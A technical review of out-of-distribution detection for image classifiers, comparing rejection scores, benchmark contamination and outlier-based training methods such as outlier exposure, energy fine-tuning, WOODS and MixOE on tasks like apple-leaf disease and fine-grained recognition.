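An outlier set for a dog-breed classifier should not contain dogs of the known breeds, even in the background. *In or Out?* reports a check of 400 random images from each of the outlier sets most often used with ImageNet. Objects from ImageNet classes appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places, a set of scenes, and in 25.6% of those from Textures. The share was 20.2% for ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers, and 4.9% for OpenImage-O, which human labellers had screened.

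Some of this overlap affects whole categories. For example, Places has a "hayfield" category and ImageNet has a "hay" class. In other images, the known object is incidental, such as an aeroplane in a picture labelled "sky".

ID images among the supposed outliers make correct answers count as mistakes. If they make up a share q of the outlier set, even a perfect scoring method has an FPR95 of about 0.95q, because the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. That is 24% for Textures and 57% for Places. The effect can be larger for better classifiers. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background and confidently accepted the image, which the test counted as an error. A ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected the image, which the test counted as a success. Removing the ID images from the outlier set cut the FPR95 by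 more than half in some cases.

A classifier with five leaf conditions overlaps with far fewer image collections than one with 1,000 everyday classes, but a scene collection can still contain an apple tree. For NINCO, the researchers looked at every image themselves and removed the ambiguous ones. Checking a few hundred outliers takes perhaps an hour. Checking only the accepted images is quicker but overstates the classifier's performance, because known objects that it wrongly rejected still count as correct rejections.

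### Blank frames and other synthetic images

NINCO includes 17 synthetic tests of 400 images each, including plain black, white and grey frames and several kinds of noise. A faulty or covered camera can produce similar images. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. *In or Out?* recommends reporting the number of failures separately, because an average over natural photographs would not show them.

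Scores that do well on photographs can fail these tests completely. Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey frame with a ConvNeXt network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but rejected them all with a vision transformer. Softmax confidence rejected them all with the same ConvNeXt network. Plain Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM each failed more than one test on at least 21 of the 26 networks. A developer who chooses one of these scores can generate a few dozen blank and noisy frames in minutes, and every evaluation should include them.

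### Resolution and file handling

A score can also separate two collections by resolution, cropping or compression rather than by what the images show. The black borders in ODIN's test images, the resizing noise in an old set of scenes and the blur of enlarged CIFAR images all make this possible.

The remedy is to put ID images and outliers through the same steps, including the crop, resizing method and file format. Shafaei and colleagues resized their outliers to match the ID images. *In or Out?* went further and gave its synthetic images the sizes and file formats of random ImageNet photographs. Enlarging a small picture doesn't restore its detail, so the developer may have to shrink the images in the sharper collection first and then enlarge both sets.

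The developer can also save held-out ID images at the outliers' original resolution and compression, then score them again. If the classifier now rejects many of them, the score depends partly on these file properties, and its AUROC on those outliers is probably too high.

### Twenty pairings of five subjects

The tests that Techapanurak and Okatani ran on five subjects give 20 pairings of known images and outliers. For the networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights, the softmax AUROCs were:

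| Classifier | Dogs as outliers | Seedlings | Food | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | – | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Seedlings | 96.3% | – | 96.1% | 97.2% | 95.2% |
| Food | 91.4% | 54.3% | – | 91.1% | 95.9% |
| Birds | 96.4% | 96.9% | 99.2% | – | 99.8% |
| Cars | 99.3% | 87.4% | 97.1% | 97.6% | – |

Softmax confidence exceeded 90% in 18 of the 20 pairings and averaged 94.5%. A comparison with ensembles elsewhere in the same paper gives its average as 97.7%, which does not match the individual results.

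The worst result was the food classifier's 54.3% on seedlings, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points over three training runs. Adjusting the temperature, averaging dropout samples or using ODIN gave between 53% and 62%. A cosine layer reached 86.7%, and Mahalanobis distance reached 97.5%.

In the reverse pairing, the seedling classifier separated food from seedlings with a softmax AUROC of 96.1%. The difficulty therefore depends on what the classifier has learned as well as how different the two subjects look. The food set includes several salads, so the food classifier may have learned to associate green leaves with particular dishes, which could explain the difference between the two pairings.

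The cosine layer and Mahalanobis distance did not fail as severely in any pairing. The cosine layer averaged 98.4% and never fell below 86.7%. Mahalanobis distance, summed over several network layers, averaged 98.5%, with a low of 92.8% for the food classifier with cars as outliers.

Some of the best results may reflect the style of the photographs. The seedling classifier had a Mahalanobis AUROC of 100.0% against all four outlier sets, but a network trained from random weights also reached at least 99.7% on each, so pretrained knowledge of dogs or cars was evidently unnecessary. The seedling photographs were taken from above in a similar setting, and the early layers may be detecting this similarity. If so, a detector using this score might also reject a seedling photographed from the side.

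The study reports only AUROCs for these pairings, so it does not show how many outliers a working threshold would accept. If the scores of ID images and outliers followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 95% would correspond to an FPR95 of about 25%, and an AUROC of 99% to about 5%. Real scores rarely fit this assumption, but a method with an AUROC in the mid-90s can still accept many outliers.

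### Apple leaves against cars, textures and flowers

Shah ran a similar test on a task with fewer classes, using images of apple leaves in orchards from the Plant Pathology 2021 competition. Shah kept the five most common single-label classes (scab, healthy, frog-eye leaf spot, rust and powdery mildew) and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights on 8,527 images, with between 644 and 2,626 per class.

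The test used 3,135 new leaf images and three sets of outliers: 8,041 cars, 5,640 textures and 8,189 flowers. Without any outliers in training, the results were:

| Method | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | FPR95, cars | FPR95, textures | FPR95, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 100.0% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Energy, same network | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 99.6% |
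| Sigmoid outputs | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 90.4% | 66.0% | 74.5% |

In the table, the energy score gained 3.4 points over softmax confidence on cars and almost nothing on textures, and it lost about a point on flowers. These results don't support Shah's description of it as a meaningful improvement. Sigmoid outputs helped much more, although an FPR95 of 90.4% on cars is still far too high for practical use.

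Shah also measured the average cosine distance from each image to its five nearest training images in the softmax network's feature space. With flowers as outliers, this distance gave an AUROC of 81%. The softmax confidence therefore did not reflect all the information in the features about the difference between flowers and leaves.

Shah gives two softmax figures for flowers, 41.5% in the table and 58% elsewhere. Nearest-neighbour distance was much better than softmax confidence whichever figure is correct. A reversed sign could explain the discrepancy, but reversing the whole row would also turn the 77.5% for textures into 22.5%, so softmax would still perform poorly.

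With so many test images, the sampling error in the AUROC for cars is only about 0.6 points. A larger uncertainty is how much the result would change if Shah retrained the network, since the paper reports one figure per method and no variation between runs.

### Results on eight more subjects

Further tests fall between these two studies. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 on eight specialised subjects, with five choices of known classes for each. The outliers were the same eight collections as in the colon test above. The results for each subject, in order of softmax AUROC, were:

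| Subject | Known classes | Training images | Accuracy | Softmax AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | 5 | 1,245 | 66.5% | 65.9% | 84.6% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 108,060 | 78.9% | 71.3% | 99.2% |
| Food | 67 | 50,250 | 52.9% | 74.1% | 84.2% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 2,307 | 84.8% | 86.5% | 85.9% |
| Household waste | 6 | 2,310 | 90.0% | 87.3% | 94.7% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 14,625 | 99.3% | 89.1% | 97.3% |
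| Colon tissue | 6 | 46,650 | 99.7% | 90.9% | 96.3% |
| Clothing | 7 | 31,500 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 98.5% |

None of these classifiers did as badly as Shah's did on cars, but most did worse than Techapanurak and Okatani's. Mahalanobis distance was better than softmax confidence on seven of the eight subjects. When computed from the features of a frozen DINOv2 network, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 97.7% on every subject.

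Yang and colleagues use frozen DINOv2 features to filter images before applying the classifier's own rejection score. The filter rejects an image if its distance to its 50th nearest training image, measured in these features, exceeds a limit that 99% of training images satisfy. Across ten subjects, adding the filter raised the AUROC of the fine-tuned network's nearest-neighbour score from 91.1% to 99.2% on unrelated outliers. On new classes from the same subject, the AUROC hardly changed (76.1% before and 75.8% after).

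The group left rocks out of that average because the filter worked poorly on them. The rock photographs are so varied (one shows a marble countertop) that the 99% limit was very loose. Lowering the limit to 98% reduced the FPR95 on unrelated images from 52.5% to 27.9%. A developer who uses such a filter should look at the training images with the largest distances, since a few odd ones can loosen the limit for everything else.

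### Why the results differ

The closest comparison between the two main studies is between the seedling classifier and the apple leaf classifier. Both were trained on a few thousand plant images and tested with photographs from Stanford Cars as outliers. The softmax AUROC was 95.2% for seedlings and 48.2% for apple leaves, so the choice of outliers cannot explain the gap.

Dataset size doesn't explain it either. The seedling set has 5,544 images, fewer than Shah used for training. Among the eight subjects in the table above, the smallest set had the lowest softmax AUROC, but the largest had the second lowest.

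The number of classes is a more plausible cause, because an unfamiliar image can produce an uncertain prediction in more ways with 12 classes than with five. Having few classes may make rejection harder, but it does not by itself reduce rejection to guessing. The yoga classifier reached 86.5% with only four classes, while the food classifier reached 74.1% with 67.

In the eight-subject table, accuracy predicts softmax rejection fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The leaf classifier is an exception. It had higher balanced accuracy (93.4%) than the yoga and waste classifiers but was much worse at rejecting unrelated images.

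Yang and colleagues attribute failures on narrow subjects to training that compresses the features into the few directions that separate the classes. This explanation has some support from an experiment in which they trained the network to predict both the class and the part of DINOv2's features that does not distinguish the classes. Across the eight subjects, this raised the average AUROC on unrelated outliers from 91.2% to 95.6% with Mahalanobis distance and from 81.0% to 84.3% with softmax confidence.

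Compression explains the differences between subjects less well. It was severe for colon tissue and clothing, which had two of the best softmax results, and mild for rocks, which had the worst. On clothing, the added training objective made the features more varied but raised the FPR95 of softmax confidence from 19.7% to 53.7%. Compression may well contribute to the leaf result, but its severity does not predict which subjects fail.

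Differences in training are another possible explanation. Both main studies report a learning rate of 0.001, but Techapanurak and Okatani used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while Shah used AdamW. SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so weights with small gradients barely move. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so nearly every weight can move by about the full learning rate at each step. The same learning rate can therefore change a pretrained network much more under AdamW. Shah's learning rate also rose gradually over the first 4,000 steps, about 15 of the 25 passes through the data, so its effect is hard to judge from the paper.

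The food results show how much the training procedure can matter. Yang and colleagues started from ImageNet weights but used an initial SGD learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times that of Techapanurak and Okatani, and trained for 300 passes. Their classifier reached 52.9% accuracy on 67 dishes. Techapanurak and Okatani reached 80.5% on all 101 dishes with the same network design, and 75.5% even without pretraining. The high learning rate probably erased much of what Yang and colleagues' network had learned from ImageNet. Their average softmax AUROC was also nine points lower, although the two groups used different outliers.

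Shah's image augmentation may have contributed too. Random blur and changes of colour and brightness train a network to ignore fine detail and colour, which could otherwise help it tell a leaf from a car. Krumpl and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, training strategy alone can change rejection a great deal, but some kinds of augmentation did no harm. Blur and recolouring also leave a car's shape intact, so they seem unlikely to explain the whole failure.

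The network design also differs, as a ResNet-18 has 512 features before the final layer, a quarter as many as a ResNet-50. Shafaei and colleagues found that softmax confidence rejected outliers better with VGG-16 than with ResNet-50, although the ResNets were better classifiers on average, so design can affect rejection independently of accuracy. No result here isolates the effect of replacing a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-18.

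Shah changed only the outputs, from softmax to sigmoid, and their loss. The images, network design, optimiser and augmentation stayed the same, and the AUROC on cars rose by 27 points. Much of the failure therefore depends on how softmax training interacts with the other conditions. The benefit may not carry over to other tasks, because rejection got worse on average when Shafaei and colleagues replaced the softmax loss with separate yes-or-no outputs.

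A mistake in the evaluation is also possible, since the two softmax figures for flowers differ. Other researchers can check this by rerunning the baseline with Shah's published code.

### An experiment that could decide

The most direct test would be to fine-tune classifiers on both apple leaves and seedlings, first with Techapanurak and Okatani's network and settings and then with Shah's. Five runs of each of the four combinations would require 20 trainings. Researchers should test every classifier on the same images of cars, textures and flowers, processed in the same way, and compute both softmax confidence and nearest-neighbour distance.

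If the leaf classifier rejected cars well under Techapanurak and Okatani's procedure and the seedling classifier failed under Shah's, the training procedure would be the main cause. If the leaf classifier failed under both procedures and the seedling classifier succeeded under both, the cause would be the images or the number of classes. If only the leaf classifier failed, and only under Shah's procedure, the training procedure and the dataset would be acting together.

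In follow-up runs, the researchers could then test the training procedure by separately varying the optimiser and learning rate, the augmentation, and the network design. To test the effect of the number of classes, they could train a classifier on five of the 12 seedling species and compare it with a 12-species classifier trained on the same total number of images.

In Techapanurak and Okatani's study, the seedling classifier's AUROCs had standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.5 points between runs, so five runs should be more than enough to detect a 47-point difference. The runs also need little computation, since Shah trained every model on a single Apple M2 chip.

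## Training with outlier images

Training a classifier only on leaves does not require it to keep the features that distinguish a leaf from a car. A developer can encourage the network to keep them by adding outlier images during fine-tuning, with a loss that trains it to respond differently to those images. The outliers need no labels as long as they belong to none of the known classes, so they can come from public photo collections. It is harder to determine whether a network that learns to reject these images will also reject other outliers.

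### An extra class for outliers

The simplest method adds one output to the final layer. With C known classes, the outliers become class C + 1, and the network trains on everything with an ordinary classification loss. The rejection score is

S(x) = 1 − p_{C+1}

The classifier can also work without a threshold by rejecting an image whenever the extra class has the highest probability, but then the developer can't control the false-rejection rate.

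In *Controlling Over-Generalization and Its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018), Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with an extra class for outliers, which contained 15,000 CIFAR-100 images and 15,000 blends of CIFAR-10 images. Without a threshold, the network rejected 92.3% of house numbers, 87.5% of Tiny ImageNet images and 84.8% of scenes, none of which were in its training data. It also rejected 8.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Some of these would have been mislabelled, so the error rate fell from 9.5% to 4.6%. The share of test images labelled correctly also fell, from 90.5% to 86.7%.

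The method was much less reliable with CIFAR-100 as the known set and Tiny ImageNet as the main source of outliers. In this setup, the network rejected over 99.9% of scene images but only 16.3% of house-number images.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, kept the original classes and trained the network to spread its probability evenly over them when it sees an outlier. For an ID image x of class y and an outlier x′, the loss is

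L = −log p_y(x) − (λ/C) · [log p_1(x′) + … + log p_C(x′)]

where λ sets the weight of the outlier term. They used λ = 0.5 for images. With five classes and λ left out, an outlier contributes a loss of 1.61 when every class has a probability of 20%, and 3.69 when one class has 96% and the others have 1% each. The rejection score is still the softmax confidence, so the deployed classifier needs no new parts.

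After normal training, the networks trained for ten more epochs with outliers. Average AUROC on outlier sets not used in training rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10, and from 66.5% to 90.6% for a classifier of 365 scene types. A classifier of house-number digits learned to reject emojis and street-sign letters, although its training outliers were natural photographs.

### Energy fine-tuning with two margins

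The derivative of the outlier term with respect to the logit of class c is λ(p_c − 1/C). These derivatives sum to zero, so outlier exposure evens out the logits without directly changing their average. Liu and colleagues proposed a loss that controls the absolute level as well, by acting on the energy E(x). It adds two penalties to the usual classification loss:

λ · [max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))²]

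The first term penalises ID images with energy above m_in, and the second penalises outliers with energy below m_out. Each penalty is the squared distance from the margin. If m_in is −13 and m_out is −6, an ID image at −10 gets a penalty of 9 and an outlier at −8 gets a penalty of 4. ID images at or below −13 and outliers at or above −6 get no penalty. The aim is an energy gap of seven units between the two groups.

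### What the three methods estimate

These losses look different, but Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that they estimate closely related quantities. Let p(i|x) be the probability that an image x came from the ID set rather than from the training outliers. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the scores would be:

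- for the reject class, p(i|x)
- for energy fine-tuning, a score that ranks images in the same order as p(i|x), because E(x) = p(i|x) · m_in + (1 − p(i|x)) · m_out
- for outlier exposure, p(i|x) · max_c p(c|x, i) + (1 − p(i|x))/C, where p(c|x, i) is the probability of class c if the image is ID

Outlier exposure therefore also lowers the scores of images that are ambiguous between known classes. Take a five-class classifier and an image that is certainly a leaf but is equally likely to show scab or rust. The reject class gives it a score of 1, while outlier exposure gives it 0.5. A second image has only a 40% chance of being a leaf, but would certainly show scab if it were one. The reject class gives it 0.4 and outlier exposure gives it 0.52, so outlier exposure ranks the second image above the first.

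Real networks are trained on limited data and may fall well short of these ideal scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues still found that the methods performed similarly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when trained identically.

### Learning from unlabelled mixed images

A deployed classifier accumulates an unlabelled mixture of in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) images. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022) introduced WOODS, a method that learns from this mixture together with the original labelled images. WOODS minimises the share of the mixture that the network accepts as ID, while ensuring that the network rejects at most a small share α of the labelled ID images and that its classification loss stays below a limit.

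If outliers make up a share π of the mixture, and the network accepts a share A of ID images and a share F of outliers, it accepts this share of the mixture:

(1 − π)A + πF

The first constraint keeps A at or above 1 − α, so once A reaches that limit, the network can lower the total only by reducing F. For example, with π at 10% and A at 95%, the total is 95.5% when the network accepts every outlier and 85.5% when it accepts none. In practice, training uses smooth losses in place of these shares.

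In the original experiments, outliers made up 10% of the mixture. WOODS had an FPR95 7.4 points lower than outlier exposure trained on the same mixture. Outlier exposure was at a disadvantage because it treats every image in the mixture as an outlier, including the ID images.

### Results on apple leaves

Shah applied all four methods to the apple-leaf classifier that had failed to reject cars. The training outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O. For WOODS, Shah mixed them with 1,505 unlabelled leaves, so about half of the mixture consisted of outliers. The test used the same cars, textures and flowers as before:

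| Method | Balanced accuracy | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | FPR95, cars | FPR95, textures | FPR95, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject class | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 30.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% |
| WOODS | 91.6% | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% | 85.8% | 59.7% | 84.7% |

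All four methods were far better than plain softmax training, but some improved less on sigmoid outputs, which need no outliers. WOODS had an AUROC less than three points higher than sigmoid outputs on cars, and both WOODS and outlier exposure had an FPR95 about ten points worse than sigmoid outputs on flowers. Shah reports no repeated runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

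*Optimizing Three Critical Factors for Practical and Effective OOD Detection Fine-Tuning* (2023) describes a trade-off between accuracy and rejection when a network trains on outliers. The loss of accuracy was small on the leaf images, where balanced accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points, with WOODS, and rose by one point with the reject class.

Energy fine-tuning also changed the features. Shah scored flowers by their feature distance to the five nearest training images, and the AUROC of this score rose from 81% before energy fine-tuning to 98% afterwards. The energy score reached 95%, so a feature-based score is also worth trying after this kind of fine-tuning.

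### Whether the reject class is an upper bound

Shah excludes the reject class from the comparison and treats it as an approximate upper bound, arguing that it assumes known and labelled outliers from the start of training. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images, also identified as outliers. Training with the reject class provided no extra information about cars, textures or flowers. A true upper bound would come from training on those three collections.

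Other results also show that a reject class can be worse than the alternatives. On CIFAR-10, *Sharpness-aware Fine-Tuning for OOD Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average FPR95 of 37.6% for a reject class and 22.4% for the energy score after outlier exposure. The network that rejected only 16.3% of house numbers is another example.

The near-perfect leaf result more likely comes from differences in training. The reject-class network started from ImageNet weights, whereas outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning started from the finished leaf classifier and used a much lower learning rate. The finished classifier may have already lost some features that distinguish leaves from other objects, and small updates may not have restored them. The reject-class network also used sigmoid outputs, which had already improved rejection without outliers.

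The score itself may account for part of the gap. The classifier is about 94% accurate, so the least confident 5% of leaves are probably mostly ambiguous. Outlier exposure gives these leaves low scores, so the threshold has to be low enough to accept them, which also lets in more outliers.

Two more training runs would help separate these explanations. One would add a reject class to the leaf classifier, and the other would start energy fine-tuning from ImageNet weights. Shah avoided the first because adding a class disrupts a fine-tuned network's features, but gives no results for it.

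An AUROC of 100% is plausible for this task, since the network only has to distinguish apple leaves from everything else. Distances in frozen DINOv2 features came close to 100% on other specialised subjects without training on any outliers. But all the leaf photographs came from one competition, so the network may have learned to recognise their style as well as the leaves. Developers can test for this by measuring how many apple leaf photographs from another source the network rejects.

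### Instabilities and their fixes

Shah found that the learning rate mattered most for stable training. With a high learning rate and a heavily weighted outlier term, outlier exposure made the network spread its probability evenly over the classes even for leaves. In energy fine-tuning, a high learning rate prevented an energy gap from forming. To address these problems, Shah started from the finished classifier, lowered the learning rate and began with a period of ordinary classification training.

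Hendrycks and colleagues reported that training from scratch with outlier exposure can work better than adding it after training. Shah could not get training from scratch this way to converge reliably on about 10,000 images.

The energy margins also need to suit the network. Shah set m_in to the median energy of the validation leaves and m_out to the median energy of 400 validation outliers, both measured before energy fine-tuning. If the outliers have the lower median, any energy between the two margins incurs neither penalty, so the loss does not create a gap between leaf and outlier energies. In Shah's original classifier, flowers did tend to have lower energy than leaves, so a developer who copies the rule should first check that m_out is above m_in.

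WOODS was the hardest method to train. For each constraint that the network violates, it adds a linear and a squared penalty to the loss, and it raises the penalty weights if the violation continues. In Shah's first attempts, the weight of one squared penalty grew past 20, validation accuracy collapsed by 20%, and the energies of known leaves rose from about −8 towards 0. Three changes fixed this:

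- Shah cut the step size for updating the linear penalty from 0.1 to 0.001.
- The permitted false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 10%.
- A cap of 5 limited the weights of the squared penalties. The original method has no such cap.

Shah expects WOODS to do better in deployment, where the mixture may contain more outliers. The original paper assumes instead that most images in use will be ID. An app with few outliers would therefore provide a harder training mixture than Shah's.

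### Mixing known images with outliers

Outlier exposure works well for rejecting unrelated images but does little for new classes from the same subject. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Mixture Outlier Exposure* with images of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. For each subject, they held out some classes as related outliers and used the other three subjects as unrelated ones. They repeated this with three random choices of held-out classes.

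The researchers started with ResNet-50 classifiers that had ImageNet weights. They trained each classifier on about 5,400 to 7,400 images for 90 passes, then for ten more with outliers. The outliers came from WebVision, a collection of web images found by searching for the names of ImageNet's classes. The researchers removed 491,000 images related to the four subjects (birds, butterflies, cars and aircraft) so that the outliers could not reveal the test classes. However, the ImageNet weights came from training on labelled images of all four subjects.

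For the first aircraft split, outlier exposure lowered the FPR95 on unrelated images from 25.0% to 0.7% but raised it slightly on held-out aircraft types, from 70.1% to 72.2%. Zhang and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions and found that the training outliers surrounded the unrelated test images but did not cover the area near the known classes, where many held-out types lay.

Their method, MixOE, creates training images in that area by combining a known image with an outlier. In the linear version, the pixels are a weighted average:

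x̃ = a · x + (1 − a) · x′

The cut-and-paste version replaces part of one image with part of the other, and a is the share of the picture that comes from the known image. Training draws a at random. The target probabilities are a mixture in the same proportion:

ỹ = a · y + (1 − a) · (1/C, …, 1/C)

where y gives the correct class a probability of 1. The target confidence is therefore a + (1 − a)/C. With 90 aircraft types, it is 100% for an unmixed aircraft, 50.6% for an even mixture and 1.1% for a pure outlier. At a = 0, the method is the same as outlier exposure.

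On held-out types in the first aircraft split, the cut-and-paste version lowered the FPR95 to 60.2%. It was also effective on unrelated images, at 1.0%. Averaged over the three splits, the FPR95s on unrelated outliers were:

| Known classes | Softmax training | Outlier exposure | Energy fine-tuning | MixOE, cut-and-paste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 28.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Cars | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
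| Butterflies | 11.5% | 6.6% | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Birds | 31.3% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 8.1% |

On held-out classes from the same subject, they were:

| Known classes | Softmax training | Outlier exposure | Energy fine-tuning | MixOE, cut-and-paste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.6% | 79.9% | 77.6% | 70.5% |
| Cars | 43.9% | 47.5% | 53.8% | 31.1% |
| Butterflies | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.1% | 59.8% |
| Birds | 77.6% | 78.6% | 80.9% | 73.3% |

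Of these methods, only MixOE improved the rejection of both related and unrelated outliers on all four subjects, but it still accepted most related outliers on three of them. Energy fine-tuning was the best at rejecting unrelated outliers on every subject, but it made the rejection of new car models ten points worse.

MixOE also raised classification accuracy by about one point on average, while outlier exposure lowered it by 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mixtures close to the known classes act as extra training images, which help when each class has only a few dozen.

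Part of the gain comes from mixing alone. Cutting and pasting only known images lowered the FPR95 on new car models by 9.1 points, compared with 12.8 for MixOE, but raised it by 12.2 points on unrelated images. A mixture of two known classes always has a target confidence of at least 50%, so the network never learns to give very low confidence. Combining this mixing with separate outlier exposure did not help either, and lowered accuracy by up to ten points.

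### Outliers made from the training images

A developer without a suitable outlier collection can make outliers by altering the training images until they no longer show a known class. Training on these images helps only if what the network learns also applies to real outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images with added noise as outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at rejecting anything else.

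Blending known images has a similar weakness. Abbasi and colleagues also trained a reject class only on blends of two CIFAR-10 images from different classes, and it rejected just 5.0% of CIFAR-100 images. It rejected 95.4% when the reject class included real CIFAR-100 images. *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data* (Zhao, Cao and Lin, 2022) blends several known images and trains the network not to assign the blend to the class of one of its source images, without requiring it to spread its probability evenly across classes. But blends of leaves still look like leaves, so training on them probably does little to help a leaf classifier reject cars.

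Shuffling worked better for Zhang, Wang and colleagues. They cut each training image into patches, rearranged them and swapped the colour channels, which destroys the object's shape and colour but keeps its texture. They then trained the network for only 50 steps to assign equal probability to every class on the shuffled images.

They used sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even after a small change to them:

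min over θ of [max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε)]

Here θ stands for the weights, ε for the change and ρ for its maximum size. At each step, the method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This is meant to help the network also handle outliers that differ somewhat from the training ones. The researchers changed only the normalisation layers' weights in the first move, because changing all the weights severely reduced accuracy.

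For an ImageNet classifier, the average FPR95 of the energy score fell from 71.0% to 45.5%. It fell by 50 points on textures but by only 9 on Places, a set of scenes. Ordinary SGD with the same shuffled images reached an average of 50.5%, so the outliers accounted for about four-fifths of the average reduction.

The method failed on a standard ResNet-50, raising FPR95 from 57.8% to 78.7%. That network uses batch normalisation, which scales features using averages collected during training. In a version with group normalisation, which does not use such averages, FPR95 fell from 56.3% to 43.2%. The shuffled images may have distorted the stored averages, but the researchers did not establish the cause. Training on outliers can still work with batch normalisation, since the ResNet-50s in the MixOE study benefited from real outliers.

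All these tests used large image sets, so shuffling is unproven for small specialised ones. It may work poorly for leaf diseases because a shuffled leaf can still show clear scab spots, and training the network to be uncertain about those spots could reduce its accuracy.

### Which outliers to collect, and how many

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) ranks artificial outliers as least informative, images from other collections as more informative, and real examples of what the detector must catch as most informative. For an app, these real examples are photographs that users have submitted by mistake, and even a few can help.

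Fort and colleagues reached an AUROC of 98.7% with only ten outlier images, one from each CIFAR-10 class. They kept the fine-tuned transformer fixed and trained a new final layer with outputs for both the known and the outlier classes. During training, they repeated each outlier 500 times to match the 500 images in each known CIFAR-100 class. They used the sum of the known-class probabilities as the rejection score.

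But the ten images came from the same classes as the test outliers, so the result shows only how quickly a good network can learn to recognise a specific kind of outlier, such as sofas in a dog-breed app. Ten images may not protect against other kinds.

With CLIP, the names of expected outliers can replace outlier images. Fort and colleagues compared each image with captions for the known and outlier classes, then summed the probabilities of the known classes. Adding the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which were exactly the classes of the test outliers, raised the AUROC from 69.5% to 94.7% without any training.

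Variety in the training outliers probably matters more than quantity for rejecting unexpected outliers. Abbasi and colleagues suggest running candidate outlier collections through the ordinary classifier and choosing one whose images it assigns evenly across the known classes. The CIFAR-10 classifier assigned most house numbers to only five of its ten classes, so training on them would do little to help it reject outliers near the other five. The check is quick but can fail. Tiny ImageNet passed it for CIFAR-100, yet the network trained with it still accepted most house numbers.

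None of these studies measures how rejection improves with the number of outliers on a small specialised set. Hendrycks and colleagues needed only a small fraction of their 80 million web images. Each MixOE classifier used at most 70,000 outliers, and the outlier-exposure classifiers in that study used about twice as many. The classifiers in that study did much better on unrelated images than Shah's did with 1,600 outliers, but they also had a larger network, more classes and a better starting point. A few thousand images from many sources are a reasonable start, and the developer can then check whether adding more helps.

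The outlier set must not contain images of the known classes. Suppose training uses equal numbers of leaves and outliers, and powdery mildew appears in 20% of the leaves and, by mistake, in 5% of the outliers. Then for a typical leaf with powdery mildew, p(i|x) is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%, instead of nearly 100%. The classifier would reject this disease more often than the others.

The training outliers should not overlap with the test outliers either. Shah describes ImageNet-O as disjoint from the three test sets but does not report checking the images. *In or Out?* found objects from ImageNet's classes in about a fifth of the ImageNet-O images it sampled. Those classes include several kinds of car, so some of the 1,600 training outliers may show cars. This could make all four methods look better on cars, but it would not explain the advantage of the reject class, since the other methods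 used the same images.

After testing the network on outlier collections left out of training, the developer can train a final version on all the collections. Training on outliers also changes the scores of known images, so the developer has to set the threshold again on held-out known images.

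## New classes, changed conditions and altered images

A classifier that rejects nearly every unrelated image can still accept a new class from its own subject, as one trained with outlier exposure did with the held-out aircraft types. A detector may also face known classes photographed under new conditions, where the label may still be correct, and outliers deliberately altered to get past it.

### Held-out breeds and dishes

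Techapanurak and Okatani ran their held-out tests on cats as well as dogs and food. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on nine cat breeds and used three others as outliers. They also repeated the food test with the known and unknown dishes swapped. The table gives the accuracy of the ordinary classifier and the AUROC of three scores on the held-out classes:

| Known classes | Held-out classes | Accuracy | Softmax confidence | Cosine layer | Mahalanobis |
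|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dog breeds | 5 dog breeds | 95.7% | 88.7% | 94.1% | 78.7% |
| 9 cat breeds | 3 cat breeds | 89.5% | 72.1% | 73.7% | 62.2% |
| 46 dishes | 47 dishes | 87.5% | 84.6% | 85.7% | 61.9% |
| 47 dishes | 46 dishes | 87.6% | 84.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% |

Mahalanobis distance was the worst of the three methods in every row, although it had averaged 98.5% when the same researchers tested it on images of unrelated subjects, such as cars and seedlings. A developer who chose it for those results would have picked the weakest of the three for rejecting new breeds.

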